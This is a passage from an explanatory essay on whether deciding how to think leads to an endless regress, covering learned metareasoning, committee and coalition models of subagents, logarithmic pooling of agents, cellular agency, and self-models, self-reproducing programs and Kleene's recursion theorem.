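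A learning algorithm can take over some of the makers' work. *Learning to Select Computations* (2018) describes a system that learns an approximate policy for choosing computations, because choosing them optimally is intractable. The policy estimates the value of information as lying between the value of one more computation and the value of knowing everything relevant, which are both easier to calculate. Once the system has learned the policy, it can apply it without working out from scratch how to think.

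The same trade-off applies to recent language models because they can write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. *Meta-R1* (2025) gives such a model a stopping rule based on Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Its comparison of existing methods shows why a single fixed penalty on length, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), is crude.

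| Test | Accuracy, ordinary model | Tokens | Accuracy with length penalty | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 94.2% | 2,129 | 94.7% | 775 |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 64.4% | 11,099 | 55.0% | 7,950 |

Training with the penalty shortened the reasoning on school problems by almost two thirds without lowering accuracy. On competition problems, it shortened the reasoning by less than a third, and accuracy fell by more than nine percentage points. This is a reason to let the amount of thinking depend on the problem, as the 1.3 per cent rule does for the lift.

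*Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) goes further by giving an agent an explicit part for deciding how to use its computing time. On four benchmarks and with three leading models, this agent beat direct control in every matched comparison at the main budget settings. It also kept improving at larger budgets, where direct control often levelled off. The paper concludes that deciding what work is worth doing "becomes work in its own right" as runs get longer. The second level of the regress therefore exists in a working system and is useful there. But the researchers set the overall budget, so the agent doesn't have to decide how much computing to spend on the whole task.

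### Does this only move the choice to the designer?

The robot's makers still had to choose its program, and their time is limited too. Suppose they spend ten hours working out the 1.3 per cent rule, and each minute counts as one point lost, as it does for the robot. The rule gains about 0.115 points per delivery over always checking, so it would take about 5,200 deliveries to recover the 600 points. The makers could also consider whether to spend those ten hours, and then how long to spend considering that, which would put them in the same regress as the robot.

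This objection doesn't show that the robot needs an endless series of decisions inside it in order to choose. The makers are not parts of the robot, and its program runs the same way whether they chose it carefully or copied it from another robot. The objection has more force against bounded optimality as an account of what makes a choice rational, because that account relies on somebody having found a good program and doesn't say how much effort the search deserves.

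The series of designers need not be endless. The makers' own habits of thought come from teaching, trial and error, and evolution. Natural selection requires no deliberation about how many variants to try, because variants that work badly leave fewer descendants. It can therefore end the series without a first chooser, though whether such a history must itself contain something agent-like is a separate question. The resulting program did well enough against its rivals in past conditions, but it isn't guaranteed to be the best. Lipman adds that evolutionary models have to assume some behaviour for selection to work on.

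A fixed procedure can also go out of date. If the porter retired, the robot's fallback would be the stairs at 74. A check would then save 68 points instead of 77, and the right threshold would rise to about 1.5 per cent. The makers could have the robot recalculate its threshold after every hundred trips. It would then be choosing part of its own procedure, but by a recalculation rule it had not chosen.

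## Are agents made of smaller agents all the way down?

The delivery robot judges every plan by a single score, so it can rank any two plans. Suppose instead that it had to care about both speed and battery life, and its makers had not specified how to trade one off against the other. It would have no way to rank a fast route against a slower one that uses less battery. We can naturally picture such an agent as a group, with one member that cares about speed and another that cares about battery life. Some researchers think that all agents, or at least all the interesting ones, are groups of this kind, and that their members are groups too.

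### Committees with a veto

John Wentworth gave the picture a precise form in 2019. He imagined an agent that prefers any topping to plain cheese pizza and likes pepperoni and mushroom together best. If it has only one of the two toppings, it won't swap it for the other, even when offered an extra penny. An indifferent agent would take the penny. Decision theorists call such preferences incomplete. No single utility function can represent them, because it would have to give the two toppings either equal utilities, which would mean indifference, or unequal ones, which would mean a preference.

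Two utility functions do fit them:

| Pizza | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The agent accepts a swap if it raises at least one of the numbers and lowers neither. It accepts a swap from cheese to pepperoni. A swap from pepperoni to mushroom lowers the first number, and the reverse swap lowers the second, so the agent refuses both. Wentworth called the two columns subagents on a committee that acts only when all its members agree. He argued that a large enough committee can represent any preferences over finitely many options, as long as the preferences aren't circular. Someone with circular preferences would pay for one swap after another and end up back at the start. Mathematicians call the smallest number of members that works the order dimension of the preferences, which is two for the pizza.

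Committees can also represent preferences that depend on history. A traveller might prefer New York to Boston after a stay in Washington, but Boston to New York after a stay in Philadelphia. These preferences are consistent if "New York after Washington" and "New York after Philadelphia" count as different states. Wentworth's main example was a financial market, where what the traders buy as a group depends on who has the money, and no trader agrees to a deal that leaves them worse off. He suggested that people resemble such a market, and that a committee of utility maximisers would describe a person's choices better than a single maximiser would.

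Unlike the members of a market, who are separate agents, the members of the pizza committee are columns in a table. A short program running as a single process could store both columns, check them before each swap, and behave exactly as Wentworth described. As one reader of his argument put it, the committee describes the preferences, not the mechanism behind them. A gap in an agent's preferences might only reflect missing information or limited computation.

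Another reader makes the same point with the example of a diner who tires of each topping on tasting it and always prefers one they haven't tried. The diner's rule takes one sentence to state, but with ten toppings, a committee would have to work with 5,120 states, one for each combination of a current topping and a set of other toppings already tried.

Wentworth agreed that his argument depended mostly on the veto rule and not on the members. But he conjectured that evolution can rearrange a system made of subagents without ever producing circular preferences, whereas a random change to some other design would probably produce them. Systems that behave like committees would then tend to be built like committees. He offered no proof of this.

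Even a committee with real members would be only one level deep. Each member ranks all the options, so a single utility function can describe its preferences without another committee.

### Members who can make contracts

Four years later, in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth withdrew part of the argument. A colleague had convinced him that the members of a committee can often do better by giving up their vetoes. In his new example, two friends, John and David, must share a pizza. Both like cheese least and sausage most, but they disagree about the toppings in between.

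| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |

John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. So they never go from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. They could sign a contract in which each gives up one veto. To keep it fair, they can let chance decide whether a veto lapses, with the probabilities set so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before.

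Suppose they start with mushroom on a quarter of evenings and anchovy on the rest, and a waiter then offers to replace their topping with anchovy or pepperoni, with equal probability.

| Contract | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David expects | John expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/8 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 2.625 | 1.375 |
| Both vetoes lapse | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| John's lapses, David's lapses with probability 1/3 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 2.75 | 1.5 |

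David would reject the second contract, because he would lose anchovy too often. Under the third, all the mushroom evenings become pepperoni or anchovy evenings, the total number of anchovy evenings stays the same, and both friends gain 0.125. Whether or not David's veto lapses, one utility function now describes how the pair behaves, with mushroom ranked lowest and pepperoni either above anchovy or level with it. Wentworth concluded that a group of utility maximisers has an incentive to become a single utility maximiser.

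The essay lists several weak points. The friends must expect the same offers, or they may not find odds that suit them both. They also look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, which is strange unless a designer or evolution set the contract for them. Bargaining can also break down.

A defender of incomplete preferences objected that only negotiating subagents would want such a contract, because a single agent with gaps in its preferences can already avoid any course of action it considers worse. But the third contract raises both expected utilities, so a single diner who had the utilities in both columns would also choose it if they applied the veto rule to whole evenings rather than to each swap. In either case, an agent that starts out as a committee can stop being one.

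### Ngo's coalitions

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, made a more ambitious proposal in 2025. On his view, which he calls coalitional agency, an agent consists of subagents that cooperate and compete, each subagent consists of smaller ones, and so on. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had a similar idea in *The Society of Mind* (1986). Ngo wants a mathematical theory of such agents that would be "scale-free", meaning it would apply equally to a part of a mind, a person, a company and a country.

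He starts from a difficulty with merging utility maximisers. Suppose Alice and Bob each get one unit of utility per cake and want to form a joint agent. The economist John Harsanyi's standard result is that the joint agent should maximise a weighted average of their utilities. With ten cakes and equal weights, every division scores 5, so the joint agent doesn't care who gets what. If Alice's weight rises to 0.51, giving her all ten cakes scores 5.1, more than any other division. No choice of weights makes five cakes each the single best outcome. Bob could also lie about how much he likes cake, since nobody else can check.

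People solve this problem by letting one person cut and the other choose. Alice then does best by cutting evenly, and neither of them gains by lying, which economists call being incentive-compatible. Ngo suggests that subagents would likewise agree on decision procedures, because they can't foresee every decision they will face. He sketches three mechanisms, which the delivery robot could use as follows.

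- **A prediction market for beliefs.** Modules trade a share that pays one point if the lift is working. It costs 0.90 until a module that has read the service log buys shares and pushes the price up to 0.99.
- **An auction for actions.** Modules bid for the right to carry out a plan and collect the reward. The lift module expects 86 points. If it wins with a bid of 84, it makes 2 points on average, but if it exaggerates and bids 95, it loses 9.
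- **A vote for values.** The robot picks a ballot at random, so a faction with 60 per cent of the votes gets its favourite 60 per cent of the time.

Random ballots encourage compromise. Suppose each of two factions values its own favourite at 1, the other's favourite at 0 and a third option at 0.8. With 60 and 40 per cent of the votes, they can expect 0.6 and 0.4 if each votes for its favourite. If both vote for the third option, each gets 0.8. Ngo thinks that repeated deals of this kind would produce coalitions of coalitions. One drawback he sees is that a faction has a reason to start from an extreme position so that others will offer it more.

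He adds that although the subagents may have goals and beliefs, the procedure that combines them has neither. This counts against premise 3, the claim that whatever selects among plans is an agent. Settling the auction only requires finding the highest bid, which the five-line loop can do. In W-learning, modules competed for control of a robot, and a simple comparison also settled that contest.

Ngo hopes to recover goals and beliefs for the coalition as a whole. He conjectures that ideal bargaining would often lead subagents to adopt something like these three mechanisms. We could then treat the market's prices as the coalition's beliefs and the results of its votes as its goals. Even if the conjecture is right, the agent is the whole coalition, not the rule that picks the highest bid. Ngo presents much of this as half-formed, and the conjecture is unproven.

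### Can there be an agent without subagents?

One critic took the proposal to mean that every agent must consist of cooperating subagents, and objected that agents would then be divisible into subagents forever. That is impossible for a finite agent, which has only finitely many parts. The critic also asked what would distinguish agents from everything else if the theory had no lowest level. A brick, for example, consists of molecules that hold together, which in turn consist of atoms that hold together, but a brick isn't an agent.

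The critic's counterexamples were programs. A basic chess engine searches a tree of possible moves and rates the final positions with a fixed formula. It keeps its picture of the game separate from its goal and contains no subagents. A more flexible example is MC-AIXI-CTW, which approximates AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and takes the action with the highest expected reward. The approximation is weak, but it can learn a wide variety of games from scratch. It has beliefs, a reward signal and a planner, and none of these is a smaller agent bargaining with the others.

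Ngo replied that the series ends. After enough steps it reaches subagents whose domains are so simple that they hardly need new concepts, such as one that recognises shapes or one that picks up a cup. The cup subagent operates for about a second, and Ngo is willing to call it a utility maximiser with a narrow scope. It might score 1 for picking up the cup, 0 for failing and −10 for knocking it over. If a grasp has a 90 per cent chance of success and a 5 per cent chance of knocking the cup over, its expected score is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the subagent should go ahead. If the chances are 85 and 10 per cent, the expected score is −0.15 and it should wait. Ngo says there isn't much difference between planning and following a rule of thumb in a domain this small.

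This answers the objection about infinite decomposition, but it also gives up the claim that every agent contains another. Ngo still thinks sophisticated agents need subagents to cope with hard problems, particularly ones that call for new concepts, because different parts of a mind represent the world in different terms and forcing them into one scheme loses information. For example, the delivery robot's planner might find a shortcut through the loading bay, while a second module, which has no map data but has learned from past trips, might predict that the plan will fail. Ngo wants the second module's prediction to influence the decision even if it can't be expressed in the planner's terms.

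He accepts that a good enough planner could do without this. The chess program Stockfish can safely play moves that look wrong to any expert, because it has calculated so many continuations. But he expects even agents well above human level to plan less precisely in the real world than Stockfish does in chess.

The critic agreed that it can be useful to keep several incompatible models, but saw no need for them to compete. Ngo had pointed out that animals consist of cells, each of which can be seen as a subagent. The critic answered that animals have many cells because of a limit on cell size, not for robustness. If a cell doubles in width, its surface grows fourfold and its volume eightfold, so it has half as much surface per unit of volume for taking in food and removing waste. Computers don't face this limit, and nobody thinks that transistors are agents. Subagents are also missing at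 some levels of the body, since a kidney looks less like an independent agent than a cell does.

The Portuguese man o' war is a better example for Ngo. It is a colony of small organisms that each float, sting, digest or reproduce for the whole and cannot survive alone. But people easily mistake it for a single jellyfish. The critic thought this mistake showed that once a coalition works this well, its members have become more like gears in a machine, and an observer can predict what it will do without knowing it is a coalition.

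The two also disagreed about whether a real coalition would last. The critic suspected that subagents might pick a leader at random and so become an ordinary utility maximiser. Ngo replied that the members could do better by compromising than by choosing a random leader. He compared coalitions to democracies, which may collapse into dictatorships but, in his view, tend to overtake them.

The critic's argument from machine learning practice is partly out of date. The critic said that mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through a few of many sub-networks, were not worthwhile, but many of the largest language models now use that design. This gives Ngo little support, because these "experts" are blocks of the network with no evident goals or bargaining power. The critic later became less confident that Bayesian reasoning, the usual model of ideal belief, is a complete theory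 of intelligence, but remained unconvinced that coalitions were the right replacement.

### Agents as probability distributions

Ngo has since worked on a formal theory with Su Hyeong Lee and Risi Kondor. Their paper, *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represents an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, with higher probabilities for outcomes the agent favours more. This is much looser than the structural definition, since it requires no world model or search. The utility of an outcome is the logarithm of its probability. Lee, Kondor and Ngo chose this measure because most neural networks learn by maximising the log-probability of their training data.

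To combine agents, they use logarithmic pooling. With two agents of equal weight, the combined probability of an outcome *o* is

*P*(*o*) = √(*P*₁(*o*) × *P*₂(*o*)) / *Z*

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each member's gain from joining is its expected utility under the combined distribution minus its expected utility under its own:

Δᵢ = Σ *P*(*o*) log *Pᵢ*(*o*) − Σ *Pᵢ*(*o*) log *Pᵢ*(*o*)

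Suppose two members of the delivery robot both strongly favour the lift but disagree about the next best route.

| | Lift | Stairs | Porter | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 | +0.01 |
| Member 2 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.03 | +0.01 |
| Combined | 0.965 | 0.017 | 0.017 | |

The gains are in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Both members gain because the combined agent takes the lift, which they agree on, slightly more often than either would alone. This outweighs what each loses through the other's choice of fallback.

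Now suppose that the porter has retired and only two routes are left.

| | Lift | Stairs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.125 |
| Member 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.045 |
| Combined | 0.71 | 0.29 | |

Member 2 gains because the lift is more likely than under its own probabilities, and member 1 loses because the lift is less likely than under its own. Lee, Kondor and Ngo prove that the members can never all gain when there are only two outcomes. The combined probability lies between the two members' own probabilities, so if both favour the lift, the one that favours it more must lose. If one favours the lift and the other the stairs, both lose. The paper also proves that with three or more outcomes, there are groups of any size in which every member gains, though some sets of agents are so much at odds that no choice of weights benefits them all.

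The result also depends on how the members are combined. If the two members in the first example averaged their probabilities, the combined agent would take the lift 96 per cent of the time and each of the other routes 2 per cent, and both members would lose about 0.011 nats. Averaging is equivalent to picking one member at random and letting it decide. Under this rule, a group can never make one member better off without making another worse off.

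### Splitting an agent again and again

The same mathematics works in reverse, and lets us split an agent into any number of different subagents. If we replace a member of a group with subagents that combine to give the same distribution, and divide its weight among them, the group behaves exactly as before. But the subagents may fare differently from the member they replaced. For example, member 1 in the three-route case can be split into two equal parts:

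| | Lift | Stairs | Porter | Gain from the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.960 | 0.030 | 0.010 | +0.010 |
| Part A | 0.969 | 0.030 | 0.001 | −0.068 |
| Part B | 0.881 | 0.028 | 0.092 | +0.203 |

Part A almost never wants the porter, but the group calls the porter more often than part A would like. So a coalition can benefit each of its members and still harm a part of one of them, much as a trade deal can benefit a country and ruin some of its towns.

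Each part is also a distribution that can be split, so the splitting can go on forever. This doesn't conflict with the proof that a finite agent cannot contain an endless series of agents, because that proof relies on counting physical parts, and these subagents are not physical parts.

For the same reason, a decomposition doesn't show that separate processes exist. The robot could choose its route by drawing a random number and looking up the three probabilities for member 1 in a table. Nothing in it would then correspond to part A or part B, and infinitely many other pairs would fit its behaviour equally well. Another of the theorems shows that we can fix one subagent in advance, such as one that wants the stairs 98 per cent of the time, and still recover the robot's distribution by adding at least two more subagents to offset it. If almost any subagent we imagine can be fitted into almost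 any agent, the fit isn't evidence that the subagent exists. Lee, Kondor and Ngo say that the components in their theory need not correspond to an identifiable circuit in a trained model.

Sometimes the decomposition does match how the agent is built. Many neural networks end with a softmax function. If two sub-networks in such a network each produce a list of scores and the final layer averages them, the result is exactly a logarithmic pool. An engineer could disconnect one sub-network and watch the other act alone. Only an experiment like this, or knowledge of the wiring, can show that there are two processes.

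It is harder to split an agent into subagents that all gain from being together. An agent with only two possible outcomes can't be split this way. Neither can an agent that finds all outcomes equally good, because each member would have to be less decisive than the whole, and no agent is less decisive than an indifferent one. So if "coalition" means a group that benefits all its members, some agents are not coalitions, even in this very permissive theory.

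### Cells and neurons as agents

When biologists say that agents contain smaller agents, they mean physical parts. Michael Levin, who studies how bodies grow and repair themselves, holds that living things have some degree of agency at every scale, from networks of molecules through cells and organs to whole animals. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), he arranges systems along an axis of persuadability, according to how one can change their behavior. At one end is a mechanical clock, which one can change only by altering its mechanism. Next come simple circuits such as a thermostat, whose set point one can change, and then animals, which one can train. At the other end are people, who may change their plans when they hear a good argument. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* (2025), an overview of research on artificial life, summarizes this view as "Agency is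 not all or nothing".

Levin's best-known example is the planarian, a flatworm that can regrow its head. A stable electrical pattern in the worm's tissue determines how many heads it will grow after an injury. Experimenters can rewrite the pattern so that a one-headed worm carries the pattern for a different number of heads and grows that number when injured. *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) interprets the pattern as a stored goal that may differ from the body's present state, and that the cells work toward until they reach it and then stop.

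They also propose a way to measure how intelligently a system searches for a solution:

search efficiency = log₁₀(cost of a random search ÷ cost of the system's own search)

An organism that needs a hundredth of the effort of a random search scores 2. Estimates based on assumptions meant to err on the low side suggest that an amoeba-like cell following a chemical trail and a planarian worm regrowing its head do between two hundred and a sextillion (10²¹) times better than random search, which gives scores from about 2.3 to 21. The measure allows comparisons across very different systems, but it applies to a system's performance as a whole, so a high score for the worm doesn't show that an agent inside it does the choosing.

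Dennett came to accept agents at a lower level than he once had. He used to break a mind down into ever simpler homunculi until a machine could replace them. In Dennett (2008), *Competition in the brain*, he wrote that he still thought this basically right, but that he had stopped the regress of homunculi "at least one step too early". He had imagined the lowest homunculi as clerks in an orderly office. A computer's circuits do resemble such clerks, because they get all the power they need however well they perform. Neurons, he now thought, have to compete for energy and raw materials, and they do better if they gain influence in their networks. He called them highly competent agents, though not conscious in any rich sense, and wrote that if single neurons are conscious, so is athlete's foot.

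Twelve years later, Levin and Dennett (2020), in *Cognition all the way down*, observed that biologists describe what cells and proteins do in terms of functions, such as finding food or attacking invaders, while denying that they are attributing purposes. They defended treating cells and tissues as agents. Levin goes further in Noema's *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, claiming that cognition extends down to molecules. His evidence includes simulated networks of genes that can be conditioned as Pavlov conditioned dogs. After two inputs have repeatedly occurred together, one of them alone triggers the response that at first only the other could trigger.

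Chis-Ciure and Levin discuss several kinds of criticism of these claims. The philosopher Fred Adams argues that words such as "memory" and "decision" change meaning when researchers apply them to cells. On his view, real cognition needs representations that can be wrong and that present a thing under one description rather than another. Figdor objects that researchers credit distant species with the same mental functions without considering how those functions evolved. Loy and colleagues reviewed experiments on learning by association in single-celled organisms and found clear limits and at least some failures to replicate.

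Chis-Ciure and Levin reply to Adams that the worm's pattern represents a state that doesn't yet exist, and that growth can misread it and build the wrong body. This seems a fair answer to the demand that error be possible. They welcome the review by Loy and colleagues as a correction but remain optimistic. On the general question, they side with Dennett's intentional stance. On this view, to call a system an agent is to claim that certain tools for predicting and influencing it work well, and different observers may find different tools useful. Such a claim needs experimental support, but it is weaker than the claim that the cell has an architecture with a world model and a search.

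Even if neurons are agents, the regress doesn't follow. In these theories, "all the way down" means down to cells or molecules, whose own parts nobody credits with goals. An agent can also have agents among its parts without any of them selecting its plans. A neuron competes for energy and influence, but it doesn't consider whether the person should take the lift. The premise that selectors are agents would require a neuron, or group of neurons, that chooses between the person's plans and is an agent because it does so.

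### When is a group of agents an agent?

If agents can consist of agents, there should be a way to tell when a group of them forms a larger one. In *Mind Everywhere* (2026), Levin proposes that a self has goals, preferences and memories that belong to none of its parts. For example, no cell in a planarian has the goal of having one head, since a single cell can't have a head. He thinks selves arise when parts come to share a model of themselves and their surroundings, as cells do when channels between them let them share the traces of past events.

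Bennett (2024), in *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, gives a more formal answer. (This is the computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett and not Hacker's co-author.) He describes each part by the set of policies that would let it carry out its own task. The group has a collective identity if at least one policy belongs to every part's set. Suppose three modules in the robot have these sets:

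| Module | Acceptable routes | After a new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Lift, porter | Lift, porter |
| Battery | Lift, stairs | Stairs |
| Safety | Lift, porter | Lift, porter |

At first, all three modules accept the lift. If a rule from above then bars the battery module from accepting it, no route suits all three, although the speed and safety modules could still work together without the battery module. Bennett compares this to cancer, in which cells stop acting as part of the body. He also proves that the amount of freedom a system has at one level limits how well it can adapt at the level above. He says that cells and tissues in living things pursue their own goals, whereas most AI systems run on layers of hardware that never adapt during use. A graphics processor removed from a computer doesn't pursue any objective. An artificial agent can therefore be highly capable even if nothing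 in the layers beneath it resembles an agent.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Hierarchical Agency* (2024) that a proper theory of such arrangements is missing and that AI safety needs one. He compares the present to the time before game theory, when generals, gamblers and moralists all knew something about conflict and cooperation but had no common mathematics for it. He wants a theory with the same type of object at every level, so that a company and its employees are both agents in it. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract would fail, because a contract isn't an agent. The theory should also describe conflicts between levels, such as a company that gains agency at its employees' expense, and goals that one level has for another, such as a company's wish for loyal staff. Eventually he would like it to express what it means for a whole to be kind to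 its parts.

Logarithmic pooling meets the first of these requirements, since a pool of distributions is another distribution. The example of parts A and B shows that it can also describe one kind of conflict between levels, but it has no obvious way to represent what a company believes about its employees. Ngo's markets and auctions can describe bargaining, but a procedure isn't an agent unless his conjecture about the coalition's goals and beliefs is true.

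Kulveit judges whether a group is an agent by asking whether the intentional stance helps to predict it. It often does for a company and seldom for a crowd in a shopping centre. A reviewer of his essay suggested a sharper test, in which a choice shows intent if it is the only best choice for some set of beliefs and some utility function. By this test, two agents together don't always form a third. Suppose two people can each pick heads, pick tails or flip a coin, and both flip. Each flip can pass the test on its own, because a player who wants to match the other's coin may believe that the other will outguess any deliberate pick. The two flips fail the test as a joint choice. They produce all four combinations of heads and tails equally often, and the average of four utilities is never higher than the best of them, so the pair could always do at least as well by picking the best combination.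 If one person picks heads and the other tails, the pair passes, since they might want exactly that result.

The test is weak, because two strangers who happened to pick heads and tails would also pass it. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a paper on agency in living systems, sets a stricter one. To call a collective an agent, a researcher needs evidence that it maintains its own organisation and has its own standard of what is good or bad for it, beyond what the agency of its parts already explains, and complicated group behaviour alone isn't enough to show this.

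A reader asked Kulveit whether he expected the first human-level AI to be a hierarchy of subagents. Kulveit answered that he expects it to be composite in roughly the way a human mind is. He added that a larger agent need not be more powerful than its members. For example, a university's tea appreciation society has some agency, but not much. The reader replied that many agents are a poor model even of a human mind, and that the idea is far more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists, who have known about it since Minsky and mostly don't think it fits. The reader thought that an AI system built around a language model will have separate components, but that they won't have the goals or tendencies that would make it useful to call them agents.

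The reader is right that a description in terms of subagents has to be useful. It would be useful if it predicted how changing one part of a person or machine would affect its behavior, such as which habits would take over once a strong desire was gone. Describing Wentworth's diner, who refuses to swap toppings even for a penny, as a set of subagents doesn't meet this standard, because a single program that checks two numbers would also refuse.

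## Must the lowest parts lack self-awareness?

If an agent contains smaller agents, it is natural to picture the smallest as specialists that do their jobs without knowing what they belong to. Whether they have to be like that depends on what "self-awareness" means, because people use the word for at least three things:

- **A self-model** is the part of a world model that represents the system itself. The delivery robot has one if its map of the building includes a marker for its own position and a figure for its own battery.
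- **Situational awareness** is knowing what one is and where one stands in the wider world, and using that knowledge strategically. The robot would have some if it knew that its makers were reviewing this week's trips and planned its routes with that in mind.
- **Conscious experience** is what it feels like to be the system, if it feels like anything.

Situational awareness requires a self-model, but a self-model can be as simple as a marker on a map, which provides little situational awareness. Conscious experience is a separate problem. Szangolies, for example, says that his theory of inner patterns that read themselves does not imply that a creature with such patterns feels anything. The arguments here rely on limits to memory and knowledge, so they apply only to self-models and situational awareness.

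### Situational awareness as a test for subagents

*Notes on Compositional Agency*, a set of working notes on agents made of smaller agents, reports Richard Ngo's private suggestion that a part counts as a subagent only if it has situational awareness. A part with situational awareness responds strategically to its place in the wider world to advance its own purposes. The notes present this as one way to draw a fairly clear line, with the caveat that it is only the writer's understanding of Ngo's view.

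The robot's five-line loop fails this test because its only information is three numbers. A feudal worker does a little better because it has information about its own position, but it has no information that a manager set its target. A worker that had learned how to get easier targets from its manager would come closer to passing. Even the subagent that Ngo described elsewhere, which picks up a cup in about a second, seems to fail, so he may have been using the word more loosely there.

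If Ngo's test is right, premise 3 of the regress argument is much harder to believe, because few selectors would pass it. The test would also mean that even the lowest subagents are self-aware, since any part without situational awareness would be only a component.

### How many self-modelling systems can fit inside one another?

A self-model takes up memory, which limits how many self-modelling systems can be nested. Suppose the whole system has *M* bits of memory, a self-modelling system needs at least *m* bits, and each one has at most half the memory of the one that contains it. The *k*th system in the series then has at most *M*/2ᵏ⁻¹ bits. It can have a self-model only if that is at least *m*, so

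*k* ≤ 1 + log₂(*M*/*m*)

If the robot has 2⁴⁰ bits (about 137 gigabytes) and the minimum is 2²⁰ bits (about 131 kilobytes), at most 21 self-modelling systems can be nested, counting the robot itself. The second has at most 2³⁹ bits, the third 2³⁸, and the twenty-first 2²⁰. A twenty-second would have at most 2¹⁹ bits, which is too few.

The limit of 21 depends on the assumption about halving. If each system could be one bit smaller than the one around it, the limit would be about 1.1 trillion, which is still finite, as the earlier proof from counting parts implies.

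The figure of 2²⁰ bits is only an illustration, but the idea of a minimum has a well-known parallel. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that machines below a critical size can build only machines simpler than themselves, while larger ones can build their equals or better. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang suggest in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (2026) that a similar threshold may apply to AI systems that improve themselves. Von Neumann was writing about construction and had no precise measure of the critical size, so we can't use his argument to work out how much memory a self-model needs.

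The memory limit doesn't rule out the lowest parts being agents. Demski and Garrabrant's video-game player, Alexei, pursues goals without ever having to think about himself. The idealised agent AIXI is similar, since it models its environment as separate from itself. A part too small for a self-model might likewise have a goal and adapt its behaviour to reach it.

The limit also doesn't show that any part below the whole is self-aware. A robot could have a self-model, such as a map with its own position marked on it, while all its parts were loops and tables without self-models. If none of those parts was an agent, the robot would be the lowest agent in the series. So the lowest agent can have a self-model, even though the lowest parts must lack one.

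### A map that contains itself

A self-model might also start its own regress. If the robot's world model includes the robot, and the robot includes its world model, then the model seems to need a model of itself, which needs another, and so on.

The philosopher Josiah Royce described such a series in *The One, the Many, and the Infinite*. Suppose someone levels a piece of ground in England and draws on it a perfect map of England, showing every detail of the country's surface. The map is one of those details, so it must contain a smaller map of itself, which must contain another, and so on. If the series had a last map, the original map would not be perfect.

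Physical maps could be nested inside one another only a few times. England is roughly 600 kilometres long, so at a scale of 1 to 1,000 the first map would be 600 metres long, the second 60 centimetres and the third 0.6 millimetres. The sixth would be smaller than an atom.

Royce took the general principle from the mathematician Richard Dedekind, who defined an infinite collection as one whose members can be paired off exactly with the members of a proper part of it. The whole numbers meet this definition because we can pair each one with its double: 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on. No finite collection meets it (ten objects cannot be paired off with nine of them), so a finite robot cannot contain a smaller self-model with a separate element for each of the robot's elements. Demski and Garrabrant similarly conclude that if an agent is part of its world, a fully detailed self-model would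 have to be as big as the agent.

Royce thought that a self, in its complete expression, would have this endless structure, but he excluded our moment-to-moment psychological life. A working self-model can leave almost everything out. A commenter on Szangolies's essay gave the example of a shopping centre map marked "You are here". A shopper needs that marker to plan a route, but doesn't need the map to include a picture of itself. The delivery robot can use its position marker in the same way.

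### Programs that contain their own description

Leaving things out is not the only way to stop the regress. A computer program can produce its own complete text, as this one does in the language Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores some text under the name `s`. The second line prints that text, but replaces the marker `%r` with a quoted copy of the same text. `\n` starts a new line, and `%%` prints as a single `%`. The output is exactly the two lines above. Programmers call such a program a quine.

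Where Royce's map contains a copy of itself, the stored text has a gap, which the program fills by using the text a second time. Von Neumann had a similar idea for machines that build copies of themselves. Such a machine carries a tape describing the rest of the machine, follows the description to build a new machine, and then copies the tape into it.

*Embodied observations from an intrinsic perspective can entail quantum dynamics* (2020) explains the trick with two programs, Alice and Bob. Alice prints Bob's description. Bob takes any description, computes the program that would print it, and joins the two. When Bob receives its own description from Alice, it computes Alice's description and outputs a description of the pair. Alice contains Bob's description, but Bob computes Alice's instead of containing it, so neither program has to fit inside the other.

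Stephen Kleene proved a much more general result in 1938. Take any computable procedure *f* that works on a program's text and some further input *y*. Kleene's second recursion theorem implies that there is a program *e* for which

*e*(*y*) = *f*(text of *e*, *y*)

for every input *y*. In other words, we can write a program as if it already had its own text available. If *f* returns the text, *e* is a quine. If *f* counts the characters, *e* reports its own length. According to *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013), Kleene's proof in essence constructs a self-reproducing program, although he published it before anyone had built a modern computer.

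The delivery robot could therefore store a full description of its own program. If the program is 2²³ bits long (about a megabyte), a copy would fill less than a hundred-thousandth of the robot's memory. The robot could also store a description of its hardware, since a description can be much shorter than the thing it describes. For example, a thousand identical chips can be described by describing one chip and giving the number 1,000. This is consistent with Dedekind's principle, which rules out a separate element for every part but allows a compact description of the design.

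Self-description can even produce endless levels from a finite set of rules. *The expressiveness of quasiperiodic and minimal shifts of finite type* (2018) uses Kleene's technique to design square tiles whose coloured edges must match. Blocks of *N* × *N* tiles fit together in the same way as single tiles, so they form larger blocks, which form still larger ones. But the levels only get larger, so endless levels need an endless floor. A floor *N*³ tiles wide has room for only three levels of blocks, and the single tiles at the bottom contain no smaller tiles.

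### Why a program cannot keep up with itself

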